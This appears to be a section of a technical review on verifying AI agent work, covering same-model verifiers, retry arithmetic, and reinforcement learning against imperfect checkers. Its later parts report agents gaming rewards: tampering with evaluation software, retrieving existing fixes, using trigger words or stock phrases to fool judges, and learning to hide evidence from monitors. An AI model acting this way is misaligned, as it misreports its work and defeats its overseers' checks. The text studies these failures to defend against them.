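A model can also judge its own attempts well. Sun, Chen and colleagues cite a published result in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choosing among five of its own attempts per task, picked a success on about 78 of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. No method could have exceeded 86, because all five attempts failed on the other three tasks. GPT-5.6-luna, from another family, did slightly worse on the same attempts. Its cruder written scores may explain the gap, but coming from a different family gave it no visible advantage.

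### VeriHarness and its same-model verifier

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, make the strongest case for using the agent's own model. They argue that when the agent already runs on the best available model, no stronger judge exists. Their verifier uses the same model and tools as the agent but a different procedure. It starts from ten attempts at a task and splits the work between two separate contexts:

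1. A **disagreement resolver** finds claims on which the attempts differ and looks for evidence that settles them.
2. A **consensus challenger** takes claims on which all the attempts agree, works out how they could be wrong, and tests those possibilities.

A third context reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt, and corrects it where the evidence supports a change. In the paper's example, the task is to report a company's revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final one. The resolver establishes that the final report replaced the draft. The challenger checks the source and finds that the figure is in euros. Comparing the attempts could not have revealed this error, because all three give the figure in dollars.

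The researchers tested VeriHarness on five benchmarks of office work and code. These are average scores:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verifier | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with the same access, but without VeriHarness's procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
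| Best of the ten attempts, known only in hindsight | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Since the model is the same in every row, the gains come from extra attempts, access to evidence and the way the verifier uses them. The procedure also draws on knowledge from outside the model, through a library of checks written by people, such as making sure that a growth rate covers the years in its label. Removing this library lowered the score by 2.1 points with Flash and 2.3 with Opus, while merging the resolver and challenger into one context lowered it by only 0.8 points with either model. The merge doesn't test a fresh context in the sense above, because neither the resolver nor the challenger ever continued the agent's own conversation.

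Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the gains, though it could have affected scores on the benchmarks that were graded by models. A Gemini model graded APEX-Agents, where Opus gained 11.7 points and Flash 6.7. Opus graded Workspace-Bench, where Flash gained 8.9 points and Opus 6.8. On a spreadsheet benchmark that compares cells mechanically, both models gained more than 4 points.

In the same study, Opus's ten attempts on APEX-Agents agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of those claims were wrong. Attempts by one model can share errors, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten unrelated sources. The challenger never rejected a unanimous claim that was right, but it upheld some that were wrong. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed an error in a later step. Zhang, Han and colleagues also let the verifier build its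 own library from failures that an outside grader had marked. In two separate runs, the verifier learned not to treat a recalculation that matched the other attempts as confirmation.

The travel company could use only part of this design for B-417. There is only one live attempt, so a resolver would have nothing to compare it with. A challenger could still list the ways "refunded $120" might be false and check the ledger for each one.

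### Separating context, procedure and model

VeriHarness does not test a verifier that is a different model from the agent. The researchers left this out because, with a stronger verifier, it would be hard to separate the effect of the procedure from the difference in ability. But Flash and Opus scored similarly on single attempts, so each could check the other's work. The researchers have released about 26,000 attempts by the two models, so much of this experiment could be done without running the agents again.

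Each model would judge the same set of attempts, which would include its own and the other model's. Half the verdicts would come from continuing the agent's recorded conversation and half from a fresh conversation with the same record and files. Within each half, the verifier would either only read the material or also run its own checks. Two agents, two verifiers, two contexts and two procedures would give 16 combinations. Each verifier would have to accept or reject every attempt, which VeriHarness does not currently do. The labels should come from mechanical checks or people, not from any model in either family.

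The own-model effect could then be calculated separately for each context and procedure. If it disappears in a fresh conversation, the agent's earlier reasoning was causing it. If it remains in a fresh conversation but disappears when the verifier runs its own checks, changing the procedure is enough. If it remains in both cases, there is a good case for using a different model, provided that model is also a competent judge. With false acceptance rates around 15%, detecting a five-percentage-point effect would take roughly 400 failed attempts from each agent, and more if many came from the same tasks.

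## What happens when agents are trained or selected against a verifier

The false acceptance rates in the earlier sections come from attempts that weren't selected for passing the verifier, by agents that weren't trained to pass it. Once developers use the verdicts to pick attempts or set rewards, these rates can be badly wrong, even if the verifier hasn't changed. Picking among attempts gives the verifier more chances to accept a failure, and training makes the agent produce more of whatever passes.

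### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Suppose the travel company runs its agent on a copy of the booking system and repeats each cancellation until the verifier accepts an attempt. As before, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $r$ is the verifier's recall and $f$ is its false acceptance rate. Each try then ends in one of three ways. The verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability $pr$, accepts a failed one with probability $(1-p)f$, or rejects the attempt, in which case the agent starts again with the same odds. The chance that the accepted attempt is right therefore depends only on the first two:

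$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

This is the formula for precision, and the number of retries does not appear in it. With $p = 0.1$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, it gives 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the version for a limit of $N$ attempts. If $s = pr + (1-p)f$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, the chance of delivering a correct result is

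$$\frac{pr}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

For the same example:

| Attempts allowed | Correct result delivered | Wrong result delivered | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 5 | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| 20 | 49% | 49% | 2% |

Most cases go to a clerk when the agent gets one attempt, but almost none do when it gets 20, and half the customers then get a wrong result. With a perfect verifier, customers would get a correct result 88% of the time, because at least one of the 20 attempts succeeds that often.

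In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this ceiling on short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the reference. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The researchers also weighed the harm of a wrong program that passed against the benefit of a correct one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free computing.

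Retries can also lower precision when tasks differ in difficulty. The verifier soon accepts an attempt at each easy task, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where more of the accepted attempts are wrong. Suppose the agent succeeds on 20% of attempts at half the tasks and never succeeds at the other half. Precision on first attempts is still 50%. With unlimited retries, the verifier eventually accepts a failed attempt at every impossible task, and only 35% of accepted attempts are right.

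A better agent raises $p$, but it can also raise $f$. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same programming tasks and found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives from weaker models, but they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. GPT-4o writes few wrong programs, so most of its passing programs are right, even though its wrong ones pass more often.

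Resetting the pass threshold for each generator is a partial remedy for verifiers that give a score, but a fixed set of tests has no threshold to reset. On mathematics problems, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from the stronger of two generators than from the weaker at a fixed threshold. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so.

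The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt per task, an agent solved 32.5% of a set of software repair tasks. Rejecting attempts that scored below 0.5 lowered that share to 25.1%, because the verifier discarded correct fixes and the agent had no second try. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more. These figures count a rejection as a failure, so they don't apply directly to a company that sends rejected cases to a clerk.

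### What training favours

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times. Training then strengthens the attempts that earned more than the group's average reward and weakens the others. If the reward is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, the average is

$$m = pr + (1-p)f$$

Correct attempts earn $r$ on average and failed ones earn $f$. Their distances from the group average are

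$$r - m = (1-p)(r-f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f - m = -p(r-f)$$

Training therefore favours correct work on average only if $r$ exceeds $f$. If they are equal, the reward favours neither correct nor incorrect work, and if $f$ is larger, training makes the agent worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues derive the same condition in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) from a fuller model of training, in which $r - f$ is Youden's J. They tested it by randomly corrupting the rewards of a small Qwen model that was learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their model also predicts that as long as J is positive, verifier errors slow learning but don't change the final result.

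Both $r$ and $f$ are averages, and an agent can fail in many ways. Suppose the verifier accepts one kind of failure at a rate $f_k$. Training strengthens that failure whenever $f_k$ exceeds the group average $m$, and favours it over correct work whenever $f_k$ exceeds $r$.

The booking verifier from earlier has a recall of 0.69 and a false acceptance rate of 0.08, so it easily meets the average condition. But a kind of failure that always passes would get a reward of 1, which is 0.31 more than correct work gets on average. If the verifier's recall were 0.95, the difference would be only 0.05. Low recall therefore increases the advantage of exploits over correct work, as well as leaving some correct attempts unrewarded. Weak agents are at particular risk because their group average is low. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, its average reward is 0.14, so training would strengthen even a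 trick that passed only one time in five.

In the model from Rad and colleagues, training can amplify a trick that fools the verifier only if the agent first stumbles on it.

### How false acceptance rises with the same verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of ordinary failures and every failure of one exploitable kind. If that kind makes up a share $w$ of all failures, the overall false acceptance rate is

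$$f = w + 0.05(1-w)$$

Before training, 1% of failures use the trick, and $f$, the share of all failures that the verifier accepts, is about 6%. Training makes the trick more common until 30% of failures use it, which raises $f$ to 33.5%. The verifier still accepts 5% of ordinary failures, and retesting it on the original attempts would again give about 6%.

The change can look like progress. If the agent succeeds half the time throughout and the verifier's recall is 0.9, the share of accepted attempts rises from 48% to 62%. Correcting the 62% with the verifier's original error rates gives an estimated success rate of 66%, which is even further from the true 50%. Even careful testing beforehand might not have revealed the trick. If it made up 1% of failures at that point, a test with 59 failures would have a 55% chance of including no examples of it.

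### Random errors and leaky tests

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training. Of the 46 that trained a model, most concern mathematics and 44 used a model from the Qwen family. The review concludes that the harm depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

Models can tolerate many random errors. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $r - f$ was still 0.4. The result also depends on the kind of error. In the programming experiments of Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J held at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false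 rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The simple theory predicts the direction of learning better than it predicts the result after limited training.

Developers who know a verifier's error rates can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, using an appeals mechanism to estimate the false rejection rate during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the appeals mechanism sends about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. The adjustment gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Nobody has tested the adjustment against false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger.

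A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the errors real tests make aren't random. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied how such errors affect training, and fixed the main analyses before the data existed. The experiment trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 short tasks. One copy was rewarded based on the original tests, about three per task, and the other based on about a hundred generated tests per task.

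The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and about half of their false acceptances were of code with real bugs. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with these tests scored only 0.2 points below the other model, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The share of rewarded failures didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs.

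One likely reason is that a program that slips past the tests for one task doesn't help on the next, so the model had no general trick to learn. The result comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on very short tasks. An agent with a shell and an internet connection has many more tricks available.

### Models that learn to exploit the verifier

In a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the review, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn the trick. This fits the comparison with $r$, because correct answers passed more often than the trick did.

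Models also find such tricks without anyone planting them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge that could be fooled by a generic opening phrase, and 94% of the model's outputs became that phrase with no solution after it. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Rubric judges fail less visibly. In a medical experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a weak judge wrongly accepted only about 10% of unmet criteria when tested on fixed answers. During training, however, the share of the model's newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that compared the answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answer on 78% of prompts. The strong judge applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left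 out things that make an answer good.

Exploits can also spread through the examples used to train later models. In a study by Khalifa that the review covers, researchers trained six models on recorded attempts, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A company that saves accepted attempts as training examples could pass its verifier's mistakes on to later models.

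### The Qwen Team's behaviour monitor

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for tool-using agents. The team trained coding agents on real software bugs and rewarded them when the repaired code passed its tests. Before training, the team removed later fixes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it.

In a review of the agent's attempts, those that tampered with the evaluation software passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Those that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, but made up only 4% of the total. By the formula above, training should reinforce retrieval, because it passes more often than average. However, the comparison pools different tasks, so some of the gap may arise because solutions are easier to find for easier bugs.

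The team then added a monitor that reads the log of commands, network requests and file edits. When it recognises a suspicious pattern, such as a search for the original fix, training penalises the attempt. After each stage of training, a reviewing model examines a sample of new attempts and adds any recurring shortcut to the list of patterns. The results below are averages over three software benchmarks:

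| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests (sum) | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row shows why relying on the tests alone is dangerous. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would choose the agent trained without the monitor. Late in that agent's training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of passes without a shortcut fell sharply.

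The improvement is probably real, but the table may overstate it, because the monitor used in training was also used to classify passes as clean. If an agent learned a shortcut that isn't on the list, passes that used it would be counted in the first row. Independent reviewers could settle this by reading a random sample of the passes that did not trigger the monitor.

The team saw a similar problem with judges of web pages. When a judge read the code and looked at fixed screenshots, agents learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. With a judge that clicked through the page in a browser, code length stayed stable and test-set scores were higher. Unlike VeriCUA, that judge plans all its clicks in advance. For long projects, the team had a freer evaluator inspect finished code and select training examples. These worked better than random examples, but one round of selection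 puts much less pressure on a verifier than continued training does.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve, and that verifiers must develop alongside them. The experiments support only the narrower claim that several fixed rewards failed once agents found a repeatable shortcut, and that updating the monitor kept the known shortcuts in check. In Zhang's experiment, a fixed, leaky set of tests did no measurable harm to a small model. How long a verifier stays effective probably depends on whether its mistakes share a pattern that an agent can learn.

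### Countermeasures and what they miss

**Withholding checks from training** gives developers a second score that the agent was never rewarded for raising. If the verifier accepts more of the agent's work while the withheld score stays flat or falls, the agent may be exploiting the verifier. For B-417, developers could base the reward on a model judge's verdict and withhold a query to the payment ledger. The withheld check should test the same requirements as the verifier but use different evidence. If it tested other requirements, a low score might only mean that the agent was never rewarded for meeting them.

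A check held back from training misses any exploit that also works on it. In one experiment covered in Gupta and Joshi's review, training against judges that reason before they answer produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge held back to measure true quality. The check also loses its independence if developers keep choosing versions of the agent that score well on it. Using a trusted check in training helps only if it runs often. When Egashira and colleagues planted a severe exploit, they had to use a perfect checker at every second step to prevent collapse, and the model still kept producing the exploit.

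**Measuring the verifier again on fresh attempts** is a direct way to detect the shift from 6% to 33.5%. Of 100 new failures from the trained agent, the old verifier would accept about 33, far too many to be chance if the true rate were still 6%. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it judged became stronger, though that comparison did not involve training against it. Fresh measurements need reliable labels and can easily miss an exploit that is still rare. They also detect a problem only after it has happened, so the developers still have to repair the verifier and decide whether to discard the affected training.

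**Combining unlike verifiers** means an exploit must pass all of them. Adding more model judges may help little, as with the votes among judges described earlier. In one of Iyengar's mathematics tests, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct ones by only 3%, so precision fell slightly. Nine calls did help on a set of science questions.

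The Qwen Team's combination is more promising because tests and a log of actions can be used to detect different things. However, requiring every verifier to accept lowers recall, so more honest work is rejected and an exploit that passes every verifier gains a larger advantage over it. According to Gupta and Joshi, methods for combining correlated judges have not been tried inside reinforcement learning.

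**Having people audit accepted cases** catches false acceptances that every automatic check misses. In the example above, where the agent succeeds half the time, a random sample of 50 accepted attempts would contain about 3 failures before training and about 14 afterwards. People would notice the increase even if they overlooked a few failures. The sample has to be random, not limited to the cases that a monitor flags. Auditing accepted attempts doesn't measure recall, so the company should also check some rejected ones. Shi and colleagues recommend pairing automated audits with human review, but they report no training run that tests the combination.

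Developers usually repair the verifier after an exploit is found. Li and colleagues retrained their judge on the tricks that their model had found, which prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances. A fresh search then found new tricks that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time. Sanayei and colleagues point out a further risk of penalties, since earlier work found that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning can learn to hide the evidence. The Qwen monitor checks actions, which are harder to hide than reasoning, but an agent could still learn to reach the same information by a route that isn't on the list.

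Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against false acceptances that an agent could exploit during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Sauron detected 97% of simulated cheating in finished attempts, but Sanayei and colleagues did not train an agent against it. Agent-as-a-Verifier improved results on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench by giving feedback during a run, which doesn't show how accurate its verdicts would stay if they were used as rewards.

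Veritas has the same gap, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to supply verdicts for self-improving systems, in which an AI produces new versions of itself or its tools and a verifier decides which to keep. They ran a 32-round loop to improve Veritas itself. In each round, someone proposed a change to its instructions, and the researchers kept the change only if it made Veritas's verdicts agree better with the official ones on a separate set of tasks. They kept four changes. Because the loop used the official verdicts as the standard, it doesn't show what would happen if Veritas's own verdicts were used to choose which version of an agent to keep.

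Training an agent against Veritas could go wrong on some tasks, because its checks failed to accept 18 of the 33 reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. An agent that found one of those solutions during training would earn no reward for it. If the checks accepted a failed attempt at the same task, training could strengthen that behaviour instead. To test this, researchers could train an agent on Veritas's verdicts without using the official checkers, and have people label a fresh sample of attempts after each round.
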